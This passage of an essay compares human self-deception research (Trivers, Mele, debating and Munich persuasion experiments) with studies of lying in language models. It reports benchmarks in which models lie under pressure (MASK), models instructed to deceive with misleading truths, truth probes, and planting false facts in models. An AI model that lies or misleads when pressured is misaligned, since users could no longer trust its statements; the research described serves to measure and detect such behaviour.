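# Does deceiving others require deceiving oneself? People and language models compared

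## The question, and how belief is measured apart from speech

A deceiver usually says something they don't believe. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people often deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A related worry is that keeping up a lie weakens the liar's own grasp of the truth. Both ideas were originally about people, but researchers can now also test them on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, whose internal computations they can record while the model writes.

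A seller might tell a buyer that a used car runs beautifully when its gearbox is failing. This raises three separate questions: whether the seller must believe the praise in order to give it, whether sellers who believe it sell more cars, and whether repeating it to twenty buyers improves the seller's own opinion of the car. If many sellers lie knowingly and succeed, belief is not necessary, but sincere sellers might still do better. Or belief might make no difference to buyers, even though repetition instils it in sellers. An experiment in which sellers grow fond of their own cars would bear only on the third question.

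All three questions depend on what the seller believes, but the seller's word is in doubt. Answering them therefore requires a way to measure belief that does not simply take the sales talk at face value.

### Lying, deceiving and deceiving oneself

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes false, made so that someone else will believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a similar definition as the traditional one. The statement need not be false. A car seller who calls a gearbox sound while believing it ruined has lied, even if a mechanic happens to have repaired it overnight. A seller who wrongly believes the gearbox is sound is only mistaken. Some philosophers would drop the intention to deceive, because the traditional definition excludes a guilty witness who denies everything while knowing the court won't believe it,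 and they think that witness is lying.

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false, whether by lying or by making true but misleading statements. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it deceives no one. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) illustrates deception by a true statement with the American court case of Samuel Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. Bronston replied that the company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. The answer was true, but it hid his personal accounts.

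Language models can also mislead with true statements. Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a true but misleading one, and told them to deceive without lying. After two worked examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading truth 74 times. Mistral 7B picked it 22 times, fewer than blind guessing would give. Readers may reasonably doubt that models have intentions, and for them Berger mentions an alternative definition, under which a system deceives when it causes false beliefs because those beliefs serve its goals.

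Self-deception means forming or keeping a false belief, against the evidence one has, because one is motivated to. Calling this "lying to oneself" has caused a good deal of trouble, and it does not fit the traditional definition of lying, which requires another person to hear the lie.

### Two paradoxes

If self-deception were ordinary deception with one person in both roles, the seller would have to believe as deceiver that the gearbox is failing and as victim that it is sound. Holding both beliefs at the same time looks impossible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls this the static paradox. The dynamic paradox is that the seller would have to know the plan to carry it out, but the plan would work only if the seller did not know it.

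A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception cannot happen. Most have looked for a way out, and the ways out fall into two families.

One family of accounts of self-deception divides the mind, either over time or into parts. In a division over time, an official might destroy the records of a crime and forge a diary, counting on a poor memory, then read the diary a year later and sincerely believe he is innocent. He never holds both beliefs at once. In a division into parts, the part of the mind that plans the deception is hidden from the part that believes it. The philosopher Donald Davidson required only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes, while others have proposed something close to a second agent with its own beliefs and aims.

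Both versions have problems. Much self-deception happens too quickly for the official's method to explain it: an author can become convinced that a rejected article is excellent while still reading the referees' accurate criticisms of it. Positing hidden parts of the mind removes the paradoxes, but those parts are about as puzzling as what they were meant to explain.

The other family of accounts does not model self-deception on ordinary deception. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Alfred Mele. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) traces the paradoxes to two assumptions and rejects both: that a deceiver must know or truly believe the opposite of what the victim comes to believe, and that deceiving is always intentional. On his account, people who deceive themselves typically want something to be true, and this desire can bias how they handle the evidence without their planning it.

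Mele relies on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy caffeine consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When Kunda described the danger as mild, the difference among the women disappeared. The threatened women may have read more critically or less carefully. Either would explain the result without requiring that a woman first accepted the article and then persuaded herself to reject it.

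Mele's later paper *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (2012) lists four conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception. The belief is false, some motive biases how the person treats the relevant evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief without a freak chain of events, and the evidence the person has favours the opposite. Mele also borrows from psychology an account of when the bias sets in, which holds that the more people dread being wrong in holding a belief, the more evidence they demand for it. The car seller loses a sale by wrongly thinking the car is bad, but somebody else pays for a gearbox if the seller wrongly thinks it is good. The seller therefore needs little evidence to believe that the car is sound.

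Critics reply that this account leaves out the discomfort of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, a student who says that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her marks, avoids her teacher, and feels dread when an email about her performance arrives. To critics, this suggests that she knows she is doing badly. Mele answers that a suspicion is enough to explain the dread, and that a person can believe something while suspecting that it may be false. Another objection is that people often badly want something to be true without coming to believe it, so desire alone cannot explain self-deception. The account based on harmful errors partly answers this objection, though it does not predict each case.

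Mele's account seems the better starting point because it covers the ordinary cases with mechanisms that psychologists had found for other reasons, though it may not cover Ellen. The disagreement also affects how to test for self-deception. If the mind is divided, it still holds the true belief, and a clever enough test might detect it. But if Mele is right, there may be no such belief to detect. A seller who hears the gearbox grinding and blames cold weather is self-deceived but has never believed that it is failing, so a test for hidden knowledge would find none.

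### Measuring belief in people

The simplest way to separate a seller's beliefs from sales talk is to ask the seller in private, with no buyer to persuade, and pay for accuracy. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how to set the payment so that the seller expects to earn the most by answering honestly. For example, the seller states a probability x that the gearbox will last the year. The experimenter pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it lasts and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. This is a version of the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used.

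Suppose the seller privately puts the chance at 30%. Reporting 0.3 gives an expected payment of 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91, or 79 cents. Repeating the sales pitch by reporting 0.9 gives 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.19, or 43 cents. No other report has a higher expected payment than 0.3, so a seller who still reports 0.9 probably believes it. This assumes the seller wants to maximise expected money. In practice, the payment has to outweigh whatever else the seller cares about, such as not looking like a cheat in front of the experimenter.

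Paid reports measure belief at one moment. To test whether telling a lie changes what the liar believes, experimenters also use memory tests. They ask people days or weeks later what happened, score the answers against a record of the facts, and compare people who lied about the event with people who told the truth about it or said nothing. Experimenters need this comparison to separate the effect of lying from ordinary forgetting.

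### Measuring belief in language models

Payment is no use with a model because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the model cannot receive money promised under the Brier formula, and it is unclear whether it would care. Researchers can instead ask the model the same question with and without a reason to lie.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this into a test with 1,500 cases. Each case has a proposition whose truth is known, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief on the matter and so cannot have lied about it. They also give the model a task in which a falsehood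 would be convenient. A second model identifies the position taken in each answer, and the researchers count a lie if the position in the task differs from the one in the neutral answers.

This comparison does not use the true poverty rate, which counts only towards a separate accuracy score. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4%, and still says 4% under pressure, is honest but misinformed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a test of knowledge cannot stand in for a test of honesty. In the published ranking, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, though newer models have long since replaced those tested.

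To test the automatic labels, Ren and colleagues checked 150 cases by hand and agreed with the label in 86% of them. They also removed the pressure on one model, GPT-4o, after it had answered, and asked whether its previous statement had been true. Its answers matched their labels 84% of the time.

One weakness of MASK is that the researchers wrote the intention to mislead into the situations instead of checking for it. In one of the six kinds of case, described in a table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. This kind of case has no neutral question, so the scorer has to assume that the model believes what it has just read. More fundamentally, the answer to a neutral question is still something the model says, so MASK would count a model as sincere if it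 told the same falsehood with or without pressure.

Another test is whether the supposed belief affects other behavior. A seller who believes in the car will lend it to a daughter for a long trip and will argue with a mechanic who criticizes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built similar tests for false facts they had planted in models, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). To see whether a model reasons from the claim, they ask for a smart oven's software or an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, without mentioning the claim, and check which temperature the answer is based on. To see whether the model defends the claim, they tell it that it has just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or they have a second model argue against the claim over four turns. An answer that a model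 has only learned to recite should not hold up for long under these tests.

The last tool does without the model's words. While a model processes text it computes a great many numbers internally, its activations. Researchers feed it statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations for each, and fit a simple classifier that tells the two groups apart. Such a classifier is a truth probe. In its usual form it is a weighted sum of activations passed through a logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

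s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights that the fitting procedure finds, b is a constant, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. With two activations, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, a statement that produces activations of 2 and −1 gets s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and so p = 0.82. A statement that produces 0 and 1 gets s = −0.5 and p = 0.38. Each set of activations can be treated as a point in space. The weights define a direction in that space, called the truth direction, and moving along it increases p.

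*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted its truth probes with only 800 true and 800 false statements. Accuracy varies a lot between models, though. Berger's probes, which used about 6,200 statements, correctly classified about 90% of unseen statements for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 61 to 73% for Gemma and Mistral. Truth probes are also poor at catching statements that are true but misleading. For Llama, a probe trained on bare statements flagged 84% of lies but only 54% of misleading truths.

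The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one true and one false statement, only 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the probe ranks false statements above true ones more often than not, and at 0 it separates them perfectly but in reverse. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if they were 0.99, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.92, although the probe would then be rating every statement as almost certainly true.

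### Do models have beliefs to measure?

This discussion assumes that a model has beliefs, which some researchers deny. They argue that a language model only predicts the next piece of text, so it does not know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, yet people still track the truth, at least some of the time, because doing so helps. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the answer being no.

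A shorter argument holds that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out this argument and then raises the harder problem that a mind can represent something without believing it, as when one imagines or supposes it. Belief differs in that its standard is truth, so a false belief is defective. The short argument does not show that anything inside a model is subject to that standard.

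One can set aside what belief is and test what attributing beliefs helps to predict. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposed looking for sensitivity to new information and for logical consistency, and noted that strict definitions of belief would exclude many beliefs of real people. The most thorough version of this approach so far is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they gave a model 16 different requests, including a plain probability, a yes-or-no decision, and bets at various odds. They assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. They estimated this number from some of the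 answers and used it to predict the others.

This worked well for the most capable models, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a ranking measure that extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. It should have failed if the answers were just reactions to wording. In the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of the predictive power. Weaker models did worse, and often changed their decision when the same choice was presented as a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt that anyone could find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone now looks too strong for capable models in problems of this kind.

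Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every number and still decline to call this belief. That seems right, but it does little harm if "belief" is shorthand for what a model treats as true, judged by its internal state and its behaviour across contexts, with no claim about consciousness. A more serious limit is that none of the 16 requests gave the model a reason to lie, so the result supports MASK's premise that neutral answers reflect something stable, but doesn't show what happens under pressure. Another is that a belief in this sense can depend on the conversation as much as on the model. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models then gave depended on which piece of reasoning they had happened to write.

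Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in working out what to say. A probe's high AUROC is evidence of accuracy, and perhaps of uniformity, but not of use, because a probe can decode information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a buyer might work out that a gearbox is bad from the oil on the seller's sleeves, even though the oil plays no part in the seller's choice of words.

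Testing whether a model uses a representation requires changing that representation. Researchers push the activations along the truth direction towards "false" and check whether the output changes as it should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine doing this to a model's representation of the fact that umbrellas keep people dry, then asking the model what to take out into the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was relying on that representation. This result is easy to interpret because the test involves a single fact and an obvious right answer, but interpretation is harder in general. What a model does with a belief depends on what it is trying to do, and a model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs just as much as an honest one does.

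## Trivers's theory of self-deception and the experiments that test it

Trivers first published his theory in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins had argued that deceit is common wherever animals communicate. Trivers reasoned that, if so, natural selection should favour animals that spot deceit, and this in turn should favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives and so don't reveal them. He thought it naive to assume that evolution always produces minds with an ever more accurate picture of the world.

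### The argument

In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), Trivers argued that an animal living alone would have little to gain by misrepresenting the world to itself. Among animals that compete with their own kind, however, one can often gain by misleading another. The victim loses, so selection favours noticing the signs of deceit, and animals that notice them often turn on the deceiver. A person telling a lie that matters is under stress, which a listener might notice from the liar's eye movements, tone of voice or sweating palms. A person who is unaware of deceiving anyone is not under that stress and so doesn't show these signs.

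A car seller who knows the gearbox is failing has to praise the car while worrying about the buyer's next question. A seller who has convinced himself that the gearbox is noisy only because of cold weather can describe the car as he sees it. But he will also act on that false belief when no buyer is around, and may lose money by it. Suppose that believing the gearbox is sound raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 55%, and that a sale is worth $1,000. The belief is then worth $50. If it also leads him to take a long drive with more than a one in eight chance of ending in a $400 tow, his expected loss is more than $50, and he would have done better to know the truth. Trivers accepts that self-deception can do this kind of harm, and blames it for disasters as large as the American war in Vietnam.

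Self-deception is only one way to hide the signs of a lie, even if hiding them is very useful. Selection could instead have produced people who lie calmly, with a steady voice and dry palms, while still knowing the truth. Trivers's argument therefore needs the further assumption that calm lying is hard to evolve or hard to do convincingly.

Trivers developed the fullest version of the theory with the psychologist William von Hippel. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), they argue that a deceiver who believes the falsehood gains in three ways. The deceiver shows fewer cues that reveal the deception. The deceiver also avoids the mental effort of lying, such as keeping the true story and the invented one apart. Finally, if the deception is discovered, the victim may punish the deceiver less.

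The last of these benefits depends on whether the victim can tell an honest mistake from a lie. A buyer stranded with a broken gearbox may forgive a seller who made an honest mistake, but a seller who lied can claim to have made one too. Trivers reports that he used to steal pens, matches and chalk without noticing, and once took chalk he needed for the lecture he was giving. If anyone challenged him, he could be surprised and deny with complete confidence that he had meant to do it.

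Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves appear more confident, which brings social advantages whether or not they are telling a particular lie. Overrating oneself is common. Trivers cites surveys in which 80% of American high school seniors rated their leadership ability above average, and 94% of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession. Most experiments on the theory study this kind of self-deception, because researchers can compare how well people think they performed with how well they did.

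### Where the truth goes

In Trivers's 2000 version of the theory, a self-deceiver stores the truth in the unconscious mind and the falsehood in the conscious mind, which other people see first. Like some philosophers, Trivers explains self-deception by dividing the mind.

His main evidence for the division is an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, who played people recordings of voices and asked them which were their own. They also measured how well the participants' skin conducted electricity, which changes with sweating and rises more when people hear their own voice than when they hear someone else's. Some participants failed to recognise themselves, and others claimed a stranger's voice, but in both cases the skin response usually matched the actual speaker. The mistakes also seemed motivated. People began to disown their own voices after the experimenters made them feel bad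 about themselves, and began to claim other people's voices after the experimenters made them feel better. When interviewed later, nearly all those who had disowned their voice denied having done so.

This is good evidence that some part of the nervous system responds to a voice the person does not acknowledge. It is weaker evidence of a hidden belief, because the skin can respond to a familiar sound without the person having judged, consciously or unconsciously, whose voice it is.

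By 2011 the theory included several divisions of the mind instead of one. Von Hippel and Trivers propose that the mind separates conscious from unconscious memories, conscious from unconscious attitudes, and automatic from deliberate processes. The seller might fail to recall the mechanic's warning yet still avoid steep hills, or might sincerely praise the car yet feel uneasy getting into it. They also count it as self-deception when people avoid unwelcome information and so never store the truth, as when a seller never takes the car to a mechanic.

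The psychologist Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, thought that this applied the idea too broadly. In his view, self-deception requires two representations, one accurate and one inaccurate, so an inaccurate belief is not enough. He also objected to explaining overconfidence as a way to motivate oneself. He argued that someone who would benefit from trying at long odds can do so while knowing the odds, and that a false belief is more useful only when someone else is looking for signs of deceit.

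The two versions have different drawbacks. A seller who stores the truth somewhere might still use it to stay off the motorway, or recover it once the car is sold. But the stored truth might also show in the seller's body, as it did in the skin responses in Gur and Sackeim's experiment. A seller who never learned the truth can't give it away, but can't use it either. Mele's account of self-deception, in which a motive biases how someone treats the evidence, fits this second seller well. It would also be compatible with Trivers's view of why the bias evolved.

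The word "deceive" also poses a problem, because a seller who fully believes the gearbox is sound is passing on a mistake, not lying to the buyer or deceiving them. A deceiver could therefore "have to" believe the falsehood only if another part of the mind kept the intention to deceive, or if the seller formed the belief earlier with future buyers in mind. Otherwise, the theory can explain only how people come to mislead others without deceiving them.

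### The objection that people are bad at spotting lies

Natural selection can favour hiding the signs of a lie only if listeners use those signs. In laboratory experiments, listeners hardly use them. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the judgements of more than 24,000 people, who were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People correctly identified 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of true statements for lies.

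These figures put a rough ceiling on what self-deception could achieve in such experiments. If a sincere falsehood sounds just like a sincere truth, a speaker who believed the falsehood would raise their chance of being judged honest from 53% to 61%. Natural selection can act on small differences over many generations, so eight percentage points might be enough to favor self-deception, but the benefit is small compared with the harm of being wrong about the world.

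Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory experiments underestimate people's ability to detect lies. Participants usually tell lies that matter little to them, to strangers who cannot ask questions, whereas our ancestors had to deceive relatives and neighbours who knew them well and could ask others about them. An earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues, *Cues to Deception* (2003), partly supports this. Many of the 158 possible cues they examined were linked to lying weakly or not at all, but the cues were clearer when liars were strongly motivated to succeed or when they were covering up wrongdoing. In *How Private Is Private Information?* (2017), by Michèle Belot and Jeroen van de Ven, buyers who interviewed sellers face to face spotted the dishonest ones more often than chance would predict, but a richer setting did not seem to help them much.

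Another reply is that people notice more lies than they report. In the "tipping point" framework of ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), people can accurately register a lie without being conscious of it, and they become conscious of it when being deceived would harm them more than showing distrust would. A buyer might feel uneasy about the seller of a cheap bicycle and ignore the feeling, but become openly suspicious of someone selling a car. If so, experiments with nothing at stake would miss much of what listeners detect. But the evidence for unconscious detection is weak. Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalysed an earlier experiment by ten Brinke and others, and reported in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2015) that the supposedly unconscious judgements were close to guesswork.

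Defenders of Trivers could also argue that people are bad at detecting deception today because self-deception has worked. That is possible, but the theory would then fit both good and bad detection, so evidence about detection could not count for or against it. The better defence is that people detect deception more accurately when the stakes are higher and when they know the deceiver well, because experiments can test this.

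The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests in *If we can’t lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016) that a strong wish to look good, together with a limited ability to lie, can explain many apparent biases. He concludes that people's conscious beliefs do not seem to be mostly optimised for tracking reality, and that this should affect how people reason and behave. On this view, people with something to hide should deceive themselves less if they are good at lying, because they have less need to believe the lie.

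### Whether people convince themselves before persuading others

The theory predicts that people who expect to persuade someone will first shift their own beliefs in the direction that helps them do so. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* described a 2017 experiment by Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, four decades after the foreword, as the first research to support the theory. That slightly overstates its priority, because a few smaller studies had appeared in 2014.

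In *Self-Deception Facilitates Interpersonal Persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel asked people to write a persuasive speech about a man called Mark, with a bonus for being convincing. Some had to present him as likeable, some as unlikeable, and some could argue for whatever they came to think of him. To learn about Mark, they watched short videos of him behaving well or badly, and they could stop at any time. People who had to praise Mark tended to stop sooner if the first videos showed him behaving well. They ended up liking him more, and readers found their speeches more convincing.

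The seller who stops asking questions after the first favourable opinion is easy to recognise, but the link between self-deception and persuasion is harder to interpret. People who had seen Mark behave mostly well had both a good opinion of him and good stories to tell about him, and the stories might have been what persuaded readers. Readers also could not see or hear the writers, so a lack of visible or audible signs of nervousness cannot explain why the speeches were convincing.

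Solda, Ke, Page and von Hippel (2020), in *Strategically Delusional*, studied beliefs about oneself rather than opinions about a stranger. Participants took a test and then had an incentive either to judge their own result accurately or to persuade a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others overestimated their results more. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways more likely to bring good news. The researchers also found what they called suggestive evidence that the extra confidence made participants more persuasive.

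The economists Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) report the most careful test in *Deception and Self-Deception*. They gave 288 participants in Munich ten minutes for a reasoning test of 15 puzzles, each a pattern with a missing piece to pick. Participants gained two points for each right answer and lost one for each wrong or missing answer. The computer compared each participant with three others, and the best two in each group of four earned €2. Participants were not yet told who those two were.

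The experimenters then told half of the participants, the contestants, that they would meet four interviewers and could earn €15 by convincing one of them, chosen at random, that they were among the best two in their group. The other half, the control group, knew nothing about the interviews. Both groups then privately estimated how likely they were to be in the top two.

The experimenters used a payment procedure that rewarded honest reports regardless of how people felt about risk. Each participant reports their probability of being in the top two, and the computer draws another probability at random. If the draw is higher than the report, the participant gets a lottery ticket that wins €3 with the probability drawn. If it is lower, the participant wins €3 only if they are in the top two. Suppose someone believes their chance is 55% but reports 70%, and the computer draws 60%. They now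 have what they believe is a 55% chance of winning €3, when an honest report would have given them a 60% chance. Participants spent 15 minutes learning the procedure, and the experiment began only after everyone had answered four questions about it correctly.

On average, the contestants gave themselves a 62.0% chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and the control group gave themselves 57.8%. The difference of 4.2 percentage points stayed at about 4 when Schwardmann and van der Weele allowed for test scores. Both averages should have been 50%, because two of every four people are in the top two. The control group, who had no interview to prepare for, were therefore about two-thirds as overconfident as the contestants. A supporter of Trivers could say that a lifetime of persuading people has made overconfidence a habit. The experiment cannot test that, and an ordinary wish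 to feel clever would explain the control group's overconfidence equally well. The contestants' extra four points are harder to explain by that wish, because both groups presumably had it and only the contestants had someone to impress.

This result alone would be fragile evidence. The 95% confidence interval ran from almost 0 to 8.4 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after excluding one member of the control group, who reported a 5% chance. But a second experiment with 400 participants found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. With the two samples combined, the interval ran from about 3 to 9 points, so the effect is probably real, though small compared with how much people differ from one another.

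The payments for accuracy also gave participants little reason not to exaggerate their reports. If every probability is equally likely to be drawn, exaggerating by 15 points costs a participant about three cents on average, and exaggerating by four points costs less than half a cent. But the control group faced the same payments, so explaining the difference without self-deception requires a reason for contestants in particular to exaggerate in private, such as wanting their report to match the claim they were about to make.

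Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for such reasons in the second experiment. They found no sign that participants had raised their reports to seem consistent to the experimenter, were savouring the thought of winning, or wanted to feel less guilty about lying. The effect was stronger among participants who thought that confident contestants would get better evaluations. This fits a motive to persuade, although Schwardmann and van der Weele call the evidence suggestive.

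McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, criticize von Hippel and Trivers for ignoring the moral discomfort of deceiving someone. A seller who can't bear to be a liar has a reason to believe the gearbox is sound even if every buyer is gullible. The Munich finding about guilt doesn't support that motive, but the stakes were only €15 and a boast about a puzzle test, which few people would feel very guilty about.

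McKay and colleagues also observe that self-deceivers often repeat reassuring statements almost as a ritual, while seeming not quite to believe them. This fits Trivers's account less well, because if the purpose were to fool other people, the remaining doubt could show. They explain the behavior as self-signalling, in which people treat their own words as evidence about themselves. Someone who says "I am a good driver" is partly trying to convince themselves.

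*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied people outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions. The organisers assign sides at random, so debaters learn nothing about the merits of a motion from having to defend it. Yet when the researchers questioned debaters between receiving their side and starting the debate, they leaned towards that side in their attitudes, their confidence in its case and their beliefs about relevant facts, even though they were paid to be accurate about the facts. Hearing the opposing arguments in the debate did not bring the two sides' views closer together.

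The shift is striking because experienced debaters know that a draw decided their position, but it may not require a special motive. Debaters spend their preparation time thinking of reasons for one side, and doing that would probably make the side seem more plausible to anyone. The same could have happened in Munich if contestants prepared for the interview by recalling the puzzles they had solved. This explanation hardly affects the practical question of whether people come to believe their own pitch, but it matters for Trivers's theory, because the shift would then be a side effect of preparing an argument, and evolution need not have favoured it. Researchers have also studied how attitudes change after people say things they do not believe, but in the debating and Munich experiments the change came before anyone had said anything to an audience.

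### Whether belief makes them more persuasive

To test whether confidence makes people more convincing, experimenters have to change people's confidence at random and then see how others respond. Comparing confident people with hesitant ones is not enough, because confident people may also be better looking or more outgoing, or may be confident because others have always believed them. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found that students who overrated their own performance also got higher ratings from their fellow students, but any of these explanations could account for that result.

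Schwardmann and van der Weele did this with coloured balls. After the contestants had given their first private estimate, the computer showed each of them one ball from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones if the contestant was in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red otherwise. A black ball was therefore evidence of being in the top two, but each contestant had a one-in-four chance of seeing the wrong colour.

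Bayes's rule gives the size of the change in belief that a ball justifies. A black ball is three times as likely for someone in the top two as for someone outside it (0.75 against 0.25), so it multiplies the odds by three:

odds after a black ball = odds before × 0.75 / 0.25

By Bayes's rule, a black ball triples a contestant's odds and a red ball cuts them to a third. A contestant who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a black ball or 25% after a red one. One who starts at 62%, the contestants' average, should move to 83% or 35%. Two people who did equally well on the test and began at that average could therefore go into their interviews 48 points apart by chance. Participants may not have followed Bayes's rule exactly, but the balls did change their private estimates strongly.

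The control group now became the interviewers. Each sat opposite four contestants in turn, behind a partition. When a bell rang, the contestant said one sentence, giving the percentage chance that they were in the top two. The interviewer then had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language before the bell rang again. More accurate evaluations gave interviewers a better chance of winning €10, and contestants got their €15 if a randomly chosen interviewer put them in the top two. None of the 144 contestants said anything else, so none mentioned the ball. Its colour could affect interviewers only by changing how the contestants felt, spoke or looked.

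Among contestants with the same real result, those who had seen a black ball received evaluations 5.7 points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele used the random part of the signal to estimate the effect of confidence, and found that each extra percentage point of private belief raised the evaluation by 0.32 points. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.07 to 0.57, but it excluded zero. Actually being in the top two made no clear difference to the evaluations.

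Part of the effect came from contestants' claims, since those who felt more confident also claimed higher percentages. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele compared contestants who had made the same claim, private belief still raised the evaluation by 0.29 points for each point of belief, so interviewers were responding to something besides the claimed percentage. This is the strongest evidence for Trivers's idea that belief persuades in a way that words alone cannot. The encounters lasted seconds, and most of the participants were strangers to each other.

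Still, a contestant who grows confident after seeing a black ball is responding to evidence, not deceiving themselves or anyone else. This part of the experiment shows that confidence persuades, whatever its source. Estimating the benefit of self-deception requires combining this finding with the earlier result. If the prospect of an interview adds 4.2 points of confidence, and each point adds 0.32 to the evaluation, self-deception improves the evaluation by about 1.3 points out of 100. With the larger difference from the second experiment, the improvement would be about two points. Such a small benefit would rarely decide who gets the money, unless it grows considerably with higher stakes or longer conversations.

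It is also unclear whether the confident contestants did better because they leaked fewer signs of lying or because they seemed more relaxed or likeable. If leakage is the reason, confidence should matter more when interviewers are better at reading the signs. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this by first giving the interviewers in a third of the sessions a three-minute tutorial on fidgeting, touching the face, fast breathing and mismatched facial expressions. But very few contestants in those sessions happened to see a ball of the wrong colour, which made it almost impossible to separate private confidence from real performance. Taken at face value, the results contradict the prediction, because the trained interviewers picked out the better performers and ignored confidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele warn against reading much into this, but the best experiment on the theory's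 central mechanism, listeners catching liars by their behaviour, does not support it.

Lu and Chang (2014), in *Deceiving Yourself to Better Deceive High-Status Compared to Equal-Status Others*, varied the listener's status. They reasoned that people should deceive themselves more when being caught is more likely or has worse consequences, as is often the case with someone of higher status. They had participants study material and conceal it from a listener, then tested how much the participants could really remember. Those who had deceived a high-status listener remembered less than those who had deceived an equal. Trivers's theory predicts this pattern if people lose access to the truth when concealing it matters most. But people often forget things in front of someone who intimidates them, and nerves would produce the same gap without self-deception.

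None of these experiments found that a deceiver has to believe the falsehood, and some of the results count against that idea. In Bond and DePaulo's review, listeners judged more than half of all lies to be true, although the people telling them generally knew that they were lying. In Munich, if two contestants had the same private confidence but one claimed 20 points more, that contestant could expect an evaluation almost six points higher. Among contestants who made the same claim, 20 points more private confidence added about as much. The claims were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of person who makes bold claims. Belief can help someone persuade, but a person without it can often be as persuasive by claiming more.

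## Whether people come to believe what they were paid to say

A separate question is whether praising a bad car improves the seller's own opinion of it. Psychologists have studied questions like this since the 1950s, usually by asking people to argue for something they disagree with and then asking what they think. In the best-known experiment, participants lied to another person face to face.

### One dollar or twenty

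*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports an experiment on 71 male Stanford students, recruited with a sign-up sheet for a study of "Measures of Performance". Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, using one hand, and another half hour giving each of 48 square pegs a quarter turn, over and over. The experimenter sat nearby with a stopwatch and took notes, as if this were the whole experiment.

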